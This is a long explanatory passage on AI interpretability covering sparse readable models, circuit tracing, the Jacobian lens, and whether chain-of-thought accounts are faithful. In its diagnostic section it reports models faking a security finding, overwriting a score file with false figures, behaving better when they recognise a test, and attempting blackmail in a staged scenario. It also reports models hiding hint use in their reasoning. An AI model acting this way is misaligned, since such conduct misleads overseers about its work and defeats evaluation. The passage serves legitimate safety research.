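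But the 78 models assigned very different points to the same inputs, even though they usually reached the same result. If the prison uses one of these models, the points explain how the tool rated an inmate, but they don't show that the evidence supports only those reasons. An equally accurate model may have given him the same rating mainly for other reasons. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this decision-basis multiplicity. It warns that a difference in feature attributions doesn't prove that two complex models work differently. With points systems, anyone can compare the points directly.

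Singh and Castillo propose giving each inmate the lowest risk score that any of the models produces. An inmate still rated a likely reoffender would then know that all 78 models agreed, though perhaps for different reasons. This policy wrongly flagged 27.8 percent of the people who didn't reoffend, down from 43.0 percent with the points systems Singh and Castillo first trained. But it missed 31.1 percent of those who did reoffend, up from 17.0 percent.

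### What readability costs in accuracy

For data in tables, such as loan applications and prison records, using a simpler model often sacrifices little accuracy. Singh and Castillo compared their points systems with CatBoost, a program that combines many decision trees and that an outside audit had recommended as a replacement for RisCanvi. On balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy for people who reoffended and for people who didn't, the points systems scored 70.0 percent and CatBoost 70.7. The model the prisons use scored only 55.3 and missed 84 percent of reoffenders, although it is a logistic regression, a type of model that many people count as readable.

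In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team entered an additive model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports that readable models predicted defaults just as well as black boxes.

Results on a wider range of data are less favourable. *TabArena* (2025) compares methods on 51 datasets and reports how much lower the error of the best method was, on average:

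| Method, after tuning | How much lower the best method's error was |
|---|---|
| CatBoost | 7.8% |
| Explainable boosting machine (a modern additive model) | 15.0% |
| Linear model | 31.4% |

These are relative differences. If an explainable boosting machine had an error of 0.20, a 15 percent gap would mean the best method had an error of 0.17. That gap may be acceptable for a readable loan decision, but a hospital might find it too large for a diagnosis.

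An average is a poor guide to any particular dataset, so developers have to measure how much accuracy they would lose on their own data. They may also have to try several readable methods. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 of them on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines were among the best at predicting quantities, but no method was consistently best at yes-or-no classification. Models constrained to be short also took much longer to train.

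Readable models are harder to build for photographs and text, because a single pixel or letter means little. Rudin describes an image network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of training images. It might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble those of sparrows in the training images. The network adds up these similarities to reach its decision, so they are part of the actual computation. Rudin reports that it is about as accurate as the networks it was based on. But a deep network still calculates the similarities, so a user can see that the model matched two heads without knowing whether it responded to their colour, shape or the background.

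Concept-based models have the same weakness. A network first scores concepts that people have named, such as "angry tone" for a message, and a simple formula then turns the scores into a decision. Readers can follow the formula, but they can't see how the network decided that the tone was angry.

### Language models built to be read

OpenAI researchers have also tried to make the inside of a language model readable. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small models on Python code, setting all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained, so each part of the network had few connections to follow.

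They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. One task was to end a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 parts and nine connections, and it works like this:

1. One neuron detects quotation marks. Another gives a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.
2. An attention head, a component that carries information between positions in the text, uses the first signal to find the opening mark. It copies the second signal to the place where the text ends.
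3. The copied signal makes the model predict the matching mark.

The model could still do the task when the researchers froze everything outside a circuit at its average activity, but its performance collapsed when they removed only the circuit.

The model used another circuit to estimate how deeply a list was nested, by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

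On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run. The researchers spent about a day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand. They also found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a tiny fraction of the number in Qwen3.8-Max. Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to build frontier models this way. They hope to build a sparse model as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and to use sparse models to study narrow behaviours of ordinary ones, such as refusals.

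A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people could state the meaning of a substantial fraction of individual nonzero weights, far more than in ordinary models. This is progress toward understanding what each weight means, but one weight can still play different roles in different circuits.

### Choosing between accuracy and readability

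Rudin says she has worked on many high-stakes problems in medicine, criminal justice and finance, and has never come across one that required a complete black box. Babic and Cohen share her distrust of after-the-fact explanations, but they think the most accurate model will sometimes be unreadable, particularly in medicine. They want lawmakers to face this trade-off "head on" and decide when readability is worth the loss of accuracy. In their view, requiring explanations of black boxes only lets everyone pretend there is no choice to make.

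The evidence from tabular data supports Rudin for many problems, while the evidence from language models supports Babic and Cohen. Rudin proposes two rules that would help settle individual cases. The stricter rule would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. The weaker rule would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. A lender could report this using data it already has, but a chatbot developer could not do so in any useful way, because the sparse models that researchers can read are far too small to do a chatbot's work.

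## Can a decision be traced through the model's internal computation?

Chatbots aren't designed to be interpretable, so researchers have to analyze the trained model to explain its output. In the field of mechanistic interpretability, they try to work out what calculations a network performs between its input and its output, in terms that people can follow. This requires white-box access, because researchers record the network's internal activity while it runs and then change parts of that activity to see what happens.

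### Why a single neuron means several things

A transformer splits text into tokens and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. Every layer reads these lists and adds to the numbers in them. Its two main parts are attention, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately using many units called neurons.

Neurons are hard to label by what activates them because each one typically responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so that each neuron helps represent many concepts.

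For example, two neurons can represent three concepts. Suppose a network represents Texas as the activity (1, 0), music as (−0.5, 0.87) and tax as (−0.5, −0.87). A later layer checks for a concept by multiplying each neuron's activity by the matching number in that concept's pattern, adding the products and ignoring any result below zero. If the text is about Texas, the check for Texas gives 1 and the other two give −0.5, which the layer ignores. If the text is about music and tax, the activities add up to (−1, 0), and the checks for music and tax each give 0.5. If all three concepts occur together, the activities cancel out and the layer detects nothing, but the arrangement works as long as the concepts rarely coincide. However, the first neuron's activity changes with all three concepts.

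### Splitting the activity into features

Researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to undo this mixing. It converts the recorded activity into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then produces an approximation of the original activity from that list. Training penalises inaccurate approximations and lists with many nonzero numbers. Each position on the list is called a feature. In the example above, a good autoencoder would have one feature each for Texas, music and tax. People label a feature by reading the passages in which it is most active.

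An autoencoder describes the activity at one point in the network. A transcoder is similar, but it learns to predict what an MLP will put out from what goes in, so it can stand in for that step of the computation. This lets researchers follow how one feature affects the next. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the activity at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

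aˡ = JumpReLU(W_enc xˡ)

ŷˡ = W_dec(1→l) a¹ + W_dec(2→l) a² + … + W_dec(l→l) aˡ

Here xˡ is the activity that enters layer l, and aˡ lists how active each of that layer's features is. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The second line adds up the contributions of the features in layer l and all earlier layers to estimate the MLP's output.

The researchers, who work at the AI company Anthropic, trained such transcoders for a small experimental model with 18 layers and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024. The largest Haiku transcoder has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Its estimates of the MLP outputs had an error of 21.7 percent, compared with 11.5 percent for the small model's largest transcoder.

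Features are easier to interpret than neurons, but they aren't pure concepts. One feature that the researchers grouped under "Michael Jordan" responds more strongly to the word "synergy". In a study of addition, the researchers also found that they had mislabelled several features when they checked every feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They had labelled one as detecting any sum ending in 5, when it detects a 6 being added to a 9. They expect labelling to be much harder for features related to refusals, which nobody can check against a complete list of cases.

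### From a prompt to a graph

Circuit tracing uses these features to describe how a model arrived at one token of its output. It has six steps:

1. Train the transcoder. This is expensive, but researchers have to do it only once for each model.
2. Run the model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. Hold these patterns fixed, replace the MLPs with the transcoder, and add whatever correction is needed at each point to make the result match the original exactly. The corrections are called error terms.
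3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the output. With the attention patterns fixed, a contribution is simply the first feature's activity times the strength of its connection to the second.
4. Prune the graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Keeping only the most influential parts typically removes nine tenths of the features and other nodes, and about a fifth of the explained behaviour.
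5. Group features that play similar roles, such as three features that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. People do this by hand.
6. Go back to the original model, suppress or replace some of the features, and check whether its behaviour changes as the graph predicts.

The arithmetic in step 3 is the same as in the bank's loan formula. Suppose a feature for Texas has an activity of 4 and a connection of strength 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin". It contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2. If another feature contributes 1.2 and an error term contributes 0.8, the total is 4, and half of it comes from the Texas feature. Unlike the loan formula, this calculation holds for only one prompt, because a different prompt produces different attention patterns and error terms.

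### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

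In the graph, features for Dallas activate a group of features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate another group that promotes the names of capitals in general. Both groups feed into features that promote "Austin". The researchers also found a shortcut alongside this two-step route.

They then tested the graph on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, the capitals group hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the capitals group, the model's completions were no longer capitals. Finally, they ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to identify the features that represented California. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

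The researchers changed only the intermediate step and left Dallas in the prompt, so the new answer is good evidence that the model used a representation of the state to find the capital. Changing the prompt to ask about Oakland couldn't have shown this, because a model that had memorised a list of cities and their state capitals would also answer "Sacramento".

### What a causal test proves

An intervention of this kind shows that the altered activity influences the output for that prompt. Observing a feature can't show this, because the feature might be active without affecting anything. Suppose a lender uses a language model to assess applications written in prose, and the assessment changes with the applicant's name. Testing inputs would reveal the dependence. If researchers also found features for a nationality that the application never mentions, and swapping them changed the assessment,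 they would have evidence that the model inferred a nationality from the name and used it.

The test doesn't show that the label is right, that the graph is complete, or that the model uses the same route elsewhere. The changes are fairly crude. Ameisen and colleagues usually alter whole groups of features at once, often reversing their activity instead of switching them off, and they choose the range of layers in which the effect is largest. They also keep the attention patterns fixed, although in normal use a change in one feature could alter them.

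Some agreement between a graph and a test is also automatic, because the method holds activity at its altered values up to a chosen layer, which forces certain effects before that layer to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's final output. They also labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

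Their colleagues' addition example shows how easily an explanation can claim more than the evidence supports. Haiku computes 36 + 59 along parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and another that works out its last digit. When asked, it describes a different method. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. Adding 9 to itself gives a last digit of 8, which suggests that the model had used the remaining 9 twice. By that logic, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, since 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91. The experiment supports the claim that separate paths handle the last digit and the rough size, but not the explanation of which digits the model added.

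More systematic tests gave mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues compared a graph's estimates of how much one feature influences another with the effect of removing the first feature. The rankings produced by the two methods had a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They also made the same changes in the original model and in its stand-in, then compared the directions of the effects. One layer later, the similarity was about 0.8 out of 1, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short chains of causes than for long ones.

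### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they publish are successes, and even these capture only a small part of what the model does. When the work came out, Anthropic said people needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words.

The transcoder is also an imperfect substitute. Without prompt-specific corrections, the small model's largest transcoder led to the same most likely next token as the original in about 50 percent of cases. The test was demanding because the researchers left out tokens that the original predicted with more than 80 percent confidence. But even a perfect match wouldn't prove that the transcoder reaches its answers in the same way. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder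 for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another from layer to layer. The cross-layer version merged these steps into one, which makes the graph easier to read but misrepresents the original model if it does use such a chain.

The error terms account for whatever the features miss. Nobody can interpret them, and the graph doesn't show where they come from. In one example graph, about 61 percent of the influence on the output came from the words of the prompt and the rest from error terms. In another case, researchers gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software, written in scrambled capitals and broken words, and the model refused. Nearly everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace what led to the refusal. That is a serious weakness for anyone investigating misuse, because people who try to get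 around a model's safeguards often write strange prompts.

Fixing the attention patterns causes a different gap, because the method then records what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. When asked which year the Second World War ended, with the options A (1776), B (1945) and C (1865), the model chose B. The graph traces the answer to a feature that responds to tokens following "(b)". It doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because that happened through attention. The researchers had to investigate further to find three features that seem to mark the correct option, and interventions showed that these features play a crucial role.

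The graphs also leave out inactive features, which can be the ones that explain a decision. Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and other features suppress them when a question is about something familiar. To explain why the model made up an answer about an unfamiliar person, researchers need to know why the features for declining were inactive. They can add inactive features to the graph, but they first have to guess which of the millions to look at.

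Another difficulty is that larger transcoders divide concepts too finely. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during", and no feature was active for all twelve. They group such fragments by hand, which takes time and makes it harder to tell whether the model uses the same mechanism for two prompts. Automating the search for circuits would help, though Adolfi and colleagues' results suggest that many versions of this search are intractable in the worst case.

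### Independent tests and a negative result

In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' messages. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the model's internal activity, trained on labelled examples to detect one concept. The probes did better than detectors built from autoencoder features, especially on kinds of messages that hadn't appeared in training. The team then gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

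This is strong evidence against using the features as detectors when a simpler tool is available, but weaker evidence against using them to form explanations. A probe finds only what someone thought to look for, and it may pick up information that the model represents but never uses. Still, the result should worry people who trace circuits, because if the features miss information that a simple weighted sum can find, a graph made of those features may miss it too.

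Outsiders can now check some of this work. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the release of *circuit-tracer*, a software library that produces graphs for popular open-weight models and lets users set features to any value and observe how the output changes. Neuronpedia hosts a website for exploring the graphs. Users need a model for which somebody has already trained transcoders. They can't repeat the Dallas experiment on Haiku because Anthropic hasn't published its weights.

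Other groups have reached similar conclusions by other methods. Nikankin and others, cited by Ameisen and colleagues, had already studied individual neurons and found that language models add numbers by combining several rules of thumb. Li and others decoded the unstated middle step of two-step questions from a model's middle layers, and changed the model's answer by altering that step. This agreement makes it less likely that the Dallas result is an artefact of one kind of transcoder.

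### Reading unspoken words

In July 2026 Anthropic researchers published a cheaper way of looking inside a model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which turns the activity at any layer into a ranked list of words that the activity makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. It uses two formulas:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

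lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J h))

The activity at the chosen layer is h. The first formula measures how a small change in h affects the activity at the last layer, for the same token and later ones, averaged over a thousand sample texts. The second multiplies h by that average, then applies the model's own final steps, in which W_U gives each word in the vocabulary a score and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Averaging over many texts separates a general readiness to use a word from what happens to follow in one text.

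The words on the list often appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. The researchers replaced the "spider" component of the activity with the "ant" component, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated the swap on 50 questions that depend on an unstated intermediate step. It produced the matching new answer in 70 percent of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and in 54 percent for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

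The "spider" component could already contain some trace of the answer 8, so the researchers compared the spider swap with a direct swap of the answers. The spider swap took effect earlier, by about 17 percent of the model's depth, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate concept before it has computed the answer. In a calculation with two hidden steps, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 reaching the top of the list in that order.

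A word on the list may still have no effect on the output. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the readings whatever the task. Replacing it with "French" changed some answers. Asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model switched from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Only the swap showed which outputs depended on the word, so each word the lens lists is a candidate explanation that needs testing.

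The lens can read only a small part of the model's activity, never more than a tenth of the total variation. To find out what depends on that part, the researchers removed the ten strongest words at each token across a range of layers. The model could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions. It did much worse at translation and summaries, and in the strongest version of the test its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Its performance on school maths problems held up much better when it could write out its working than when it had to answer at once, so Anthropic's public summary goes too far in stating that the model "lost its higher-order cognitive functions".

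The phrase "global workspace" in the paper's title refers to a neuroscience theory in which the brain broadcasts a small part of its activity to many specialised systems. The researchers take no position on whether language models have experiences. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* contains responses from outside experts, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory. The commentary is useful but doesn't replicate the experiments. Lens readings for open-weight models are available on Neuronpedia, so other researchers can at least test the method there.

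The lens names only concepts that fit into a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It can list "spider", "legs" and "eight", but it doesn't show how these concepts relate to one another. The readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model's layers, and some later readings make no sense.

Other methods describe the model's internal activity in whole sentences. Researchers can insert recorded activity into a new prompt and have the model describe it, or train a separate model to answer questions about it. They can also train one network to describe the activity in words and another to rebuild the activity from that description. These methods can express relationships that a list of words can't, but they take much more computation, and the text may include claims that the activity doesn't support. Accurate rebuilding shows that a description carries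 information about the activity, but people may interpret the description differently from how the second network uses it.

### Diagnosing what a model did

Anthropic's researchers have applied the lens to behaviour seen in the company's own model tests. In one test, an examiner gave Opus 4.5 made-up search results alleging misconduct by Anthropic. The model ignored them and reported invented good news. The answer alone didn't show whether the model had overlooked the results, protected the company or distrusted what it found. As the model processed the results, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". The researchers concluded that the model had identified the results as a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through retrieved text.

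They also examined cases from the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release. In one, the model couldn't find a security flaw in some software, so it inserted one and presented it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" when the model changed course and "fake" at the word "add", before anything in the model's text suggested deception. In another case, the model had to improve a system's performance but instead edited the file that held the score. As it typed the false figures, the readings included "manipulation".

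These readings are informative, but they are weaker evidence than the swaps because the researchers don't describe removing "fake" in these cases to see whether the model would have acted differently. Hindsight is also a risk. A transcript of 1,000 tokens, read at 25 layers, produces 25,000 lists of words, and someone who knows that the model faked a flaw will notice "fake" on some of them. Comparisons with normal models reduce that risk. On ordinary coding tasks, the lens showed words for deception in models that developers had deliberately trained to misbehave, but almost none in an untampered model.

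The researchers ran a causal test in a staged scenario. Sonnet 4.5 played an office assistant with access to company email. It learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that day. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71 percent of them it wrote that the situation was a test. When the researchers removed the components for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", the model mentioned a test in only 3 percent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

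So recognising the test was one reason the model behaved well, and an examiner who saw only the original runs would have been too optimistic. It wasn't the only reason, since the model still refrained in 167 runs, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. The result affects how much a developer should trust good behaviour in a test before releasing a model. But the paper doesn't report any release decision that changed because of a lens reading, and its authors don't consider the lens sufficient for monitoring a model. A habit that training has reinforced often enough might bypass the words the lens can read, as continuing a Spanish passage does.

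### Why one circuit doesn't explain a long run

A graph from circuit tracing explains one token, and an AI agent that works on a task for an hour may produce tens of thousands. If an investigator could interpret each graph in two hours, interpreting a run of 20,000 tokens would take 40,000 hours, or about twenty years of full-time work. This estimate is low, because graphs grow with the length of the text, and an agent's text includes every file and web page it has opened.

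Even with unlimited time, the graphs wouldn't form a single explanation. Each treats all the preceding text as given, including what the agent wrote. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's database. The graph for the word "delete" might lead back to a plan the agent wrote forty steps earlier. Explaining that plan would take another set of graphs, with different attention patterns and error terms, and those might lead to a misleading error message from a tool. The graphs wouldn't show why the tool returned that message or why the agent had permission to delete anything. Those facts are in the logs and the configuration.

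An investigator can narrow the search by rerunning the agent from several points to see where the deletion became likely. The lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer, so the investigator can also use it to scan a whole transcript for passages to examine more closely. Circuit tracing would then be practical for a few tokens, perhaps those where the agent first proposed the deletion.

Between those points, the agent carries much of its work forward as text. A model has a fixed number of layers, so when a problem takes more steps than those layers can perform, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them as input for later tokens. An investigator would naturally start with this text because it is far easier to read than a graph with hundreds of features, but it may not accurately explain why the agent acted.

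## Can a model's own account of its reasoning be trusted?

A language model can produce two kinds of account of a decision. Many models write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model can also write an explanation afterwards if someone asks for one. Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loan applications written in prose. In its chain of thought, the model might compare an applicant's income with her debts and conclude that the bank should refuse the loan. If she then asks for the reason, the model might write that her debts were too high.

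A model's chain of thought and the explanation it writes afterwards could both be accurate, but nothing in how the model works guarantees it. The chain of thought can at least affect the answer, because the model processes it as input for everything it writes next, whereas an explanation written after the decision can't have affected it. Training mostly rewards text that resembles human writing, pleases the people who rate it or leads to correct answers. A description of a sensible method can do all of this even if the model used a different one.

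### Carrying the one

The clearest example of a wrong explanation is Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59. Circuit tracing showed that the model computes this sum along parallel paths. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that some of these paths work like a lookup table, with entries such as "something near 36 plus something near 60". But when Anthropic's researchers asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits column by column and carrying the one. It had probably learned to describe addition from texts written for people, separately from learning to do it.

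Barez and colleagues argue that chains of thought are prone to the same problem, because a transformer does many things at once and a sentence can describe only one of them. A model might retrieve the stored fact that 12 × 12 = 144 while also calculating the square root of 144. In one test, researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from the reasoning, and the model still answered 12. In another case, a model wrongly calculated the long side of a triangle as 16, then used the correct value, 13, in the next step with no correction in the text. Following the written steps would have given a different answer from the model's.

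### Planting a hint and looking for it in the reasoning

Researchers can seldom trace the computation behind a model's answer, so they often supply a possible reason themselves by adding a hint to the question. They then check whether the hint changes the answer and whether the model's stated reasoning mentions it.

Turpin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both now obsolete, in 2023. As Barez and colleagues describe it, they arranged multiple-choice questions in the prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position. The models often chose a wrong answer because it fit this pattern, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. In their chains of thought, they justified the wrong answers in detail and never mentioned the pattern.

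In 2025 Anthropic ran a larger test, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, on models given extra training to reason at length. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the study. Anthropic put six kinds of hint into exam-style questions, such as a professor's opinion or an answer key hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned it only 25 percent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

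Further training that rewarded correct answers made the models' reasoning mention hints somewhat more often, but the improvement soon levelled off. When models learned to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2 percent of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models:

1. He asked each model 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint.
2. He asked them again with each kind of hint, always pointing to a wrong answer chosen at random.
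3. He kept the 10,276 cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. He had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the reasoning acknowledged that it relied on the hint.

On average, the models acknowledged the hints in 69.7 percent of cases, but the rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate depended little on a model's size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's study. Young suggests possible reasons for the difference: his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since, and his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

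The last of these matters a great deal. Young also graded the same cases with a keyword search, backed by a panel of three models for the cases where the search found nothing. The two methods gave very different results for some hints:

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You gave this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
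| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer the grading system expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The keyword search counts any mention of the professor, whereas Sonnet had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. A model can mention the opinion, reject it, and then give other reasons for the same answer. Such cases probably account for most of the difference between 54 and 97 percent, so a "faithfulness rate" means little without the definition used to measure it.

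People who see only the final answer learn much less. In a rougher keyword count, words related to the hint appeared in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they had recognised. A simpler explanation is that a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning, but either way, an applicant who gets only the answer is uninformed.

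Models also give misleading reasons when nobody has planted a hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for inconsistencies in answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, say yes again when the rivers are swapped, and give a different argument each time. Models trained to reason did better, but their explanations weren't entirely faithful.

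### Is an incomplete account a false one?

Barez and colleagues conclude that nobody should treat a chain of thought as an explanation without checking it by other means. They estimate that about a quarter of recent papers on the technique treat it as a way to interpret models, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI. They still consider it useful for communication, since a doctor can check a written argument whether or not the model relied on it.

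Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint tests confuse an unfaithful account with an incomplete one. Any readable text has to leave out most of what happens inside a transformer, so a missing hint doesn't show that the rest of the reasoning is false. They separated two ways in which a hint can raise the probability of the hinted answer:

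direct effect = p(with hint, old reasoning) − p(no hint, old reasoning)

indirect effect = p(no hint, new reasoning) − p(no hint, old reasoning)

The old reasoning is what the model wrote without the hint, and the new reasoning is what it wrote with the hint. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with the old reasoning and no hint. If adding the hint while keeping the old reasoning raises it to 0.30, the direct effect is 0.20. If using the new reasoning without the hint raises it to 0.35, the indirect effect is 0.25. In this case the reasoning affects the answer, so it can't be just a justification for a decision the model had already made.

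Zaman and Srivastava found indirect effects even when the reasoning never mentioned the hint. They also sampled many chains of thought for the same question. One small model had almost a 90 percent chance of mentioning a professor's hint at least once in 16 attempts, though two others stayed below 50 percent. Extra attempts made little difference for the small models when the hints were in the metadata. The automated judge was poor at recognising mentions, but the results of the other tests held up when the researchers kept only the cases where no word of the hint appeared.

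Leaving out a hint doesn't make a chain of thought irrelevant. But an applicant gets one decision and one account of it, so it doesn't help her that another attempt might have mentioned the real reason. An indirect effect can make matters worse. If her name leads the model to write a harsher assessment of her finances, and that assessment leads to a refusal, the reasoning did cause the decision but doesn't show that her name influenced it.

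### When the model has to write its working down

The case for reading a model's chain of thought is strongest when the model can't do the task without one. The hints in Anthropic's study were all easy to use. A model given the hint "the answer is A" can choose A without writing anything first, so it doesn't need to mention the hint.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested harder hints on two Claude models and one from Alibaba in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). The hints included sums and riddles whose solution was the answer to a difficult maths problem. METR measured how often each model could solve a hint without writing out its reasoning. It then examined 21,272 runs in which the model had needed to write out its reasoning, and found only three in which that reasoning plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the hint.

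This result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. If the hint is "7 + 8 × 2", METR accepts reasoning in which the model claims that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, and then adds 7 to get 23. The reasoning includes every step but gives a false source for them. Under a stricter definition, which requires the reasoning to mention the hint, the models were unreliable even on hard hints. METR also used an unusual prompt to make the models follow the hints, and this prompt may have made them mention hints more often.

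Even so, the reasoning contained enough information to show when a model had used a hint. METR gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the maths problem and the reasoning but not the hint. That model detected 99.3 percent of the runs that used a hint and wrongly flagged 3.8 percent of those that didn't. The reasoning was therefore useful for checking whether a model was cheating, even when it was misleading about where the answer came from.

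Dhoot ran a similar test on 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and reported it in a blog post for a research fellowship, *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026). One of the harder hints required the model to number the letters from A = 0 and work out (X + D) mod 4. X is 23 and D is 3, and their sum, 26, leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the hinted answer is C. With easy hints, GPT-5.5's rate of choosing the hinted answer without mentioning the hint was 38 percentage points above its baseline, the rate at which it chose that answer with no hint. With hard hints, no model exceeded its baseline by more than 5 points. Dhoot notes that the models may have ignored the hard hints because they couldn't solve them or because they were less inclined to use them, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

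As models improve, they also need to write out their reasoning for fewer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could multiply multi-digit numbers without writing anything, which most of the other models couldn't do. When models could have worked out a hint silently, they usually wrote out the steps anyway. Dhoot warns that training could remove this habit, because the models don't need it.

### A test that separates the two sides

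The dispute is partly about whether a model's reasoning reveals everything important when the model needs it to reach the answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, using hard problems such as choosing among ten thyroid conditions from a patient's records. They looked at cases where the model had less than a 1 percent chance of giving the correct diagnosis if it had to answer immediately.

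They ran each case at least a thousand times with a fact such as the patient's sex, and again without it, and calculated

R = (p_with − p_without) / p_with

Here p is the share of runs that reached the correct diagnosis. If the model is right in 50 percent of runs when the record states the patient's sex and 40 percent when it doesn't, R is 0.2. The patient's sex therefore contributed to at least a fifth of the correct answers, so the reasoning should cite it at least that often.

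In the thyroid cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 percent of the correct answers from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and an entry about the hormone thyroxine influenced at least 24 percent. The model often repeated these facts when it listed the patient's details, but hardly ever used them in its argument.

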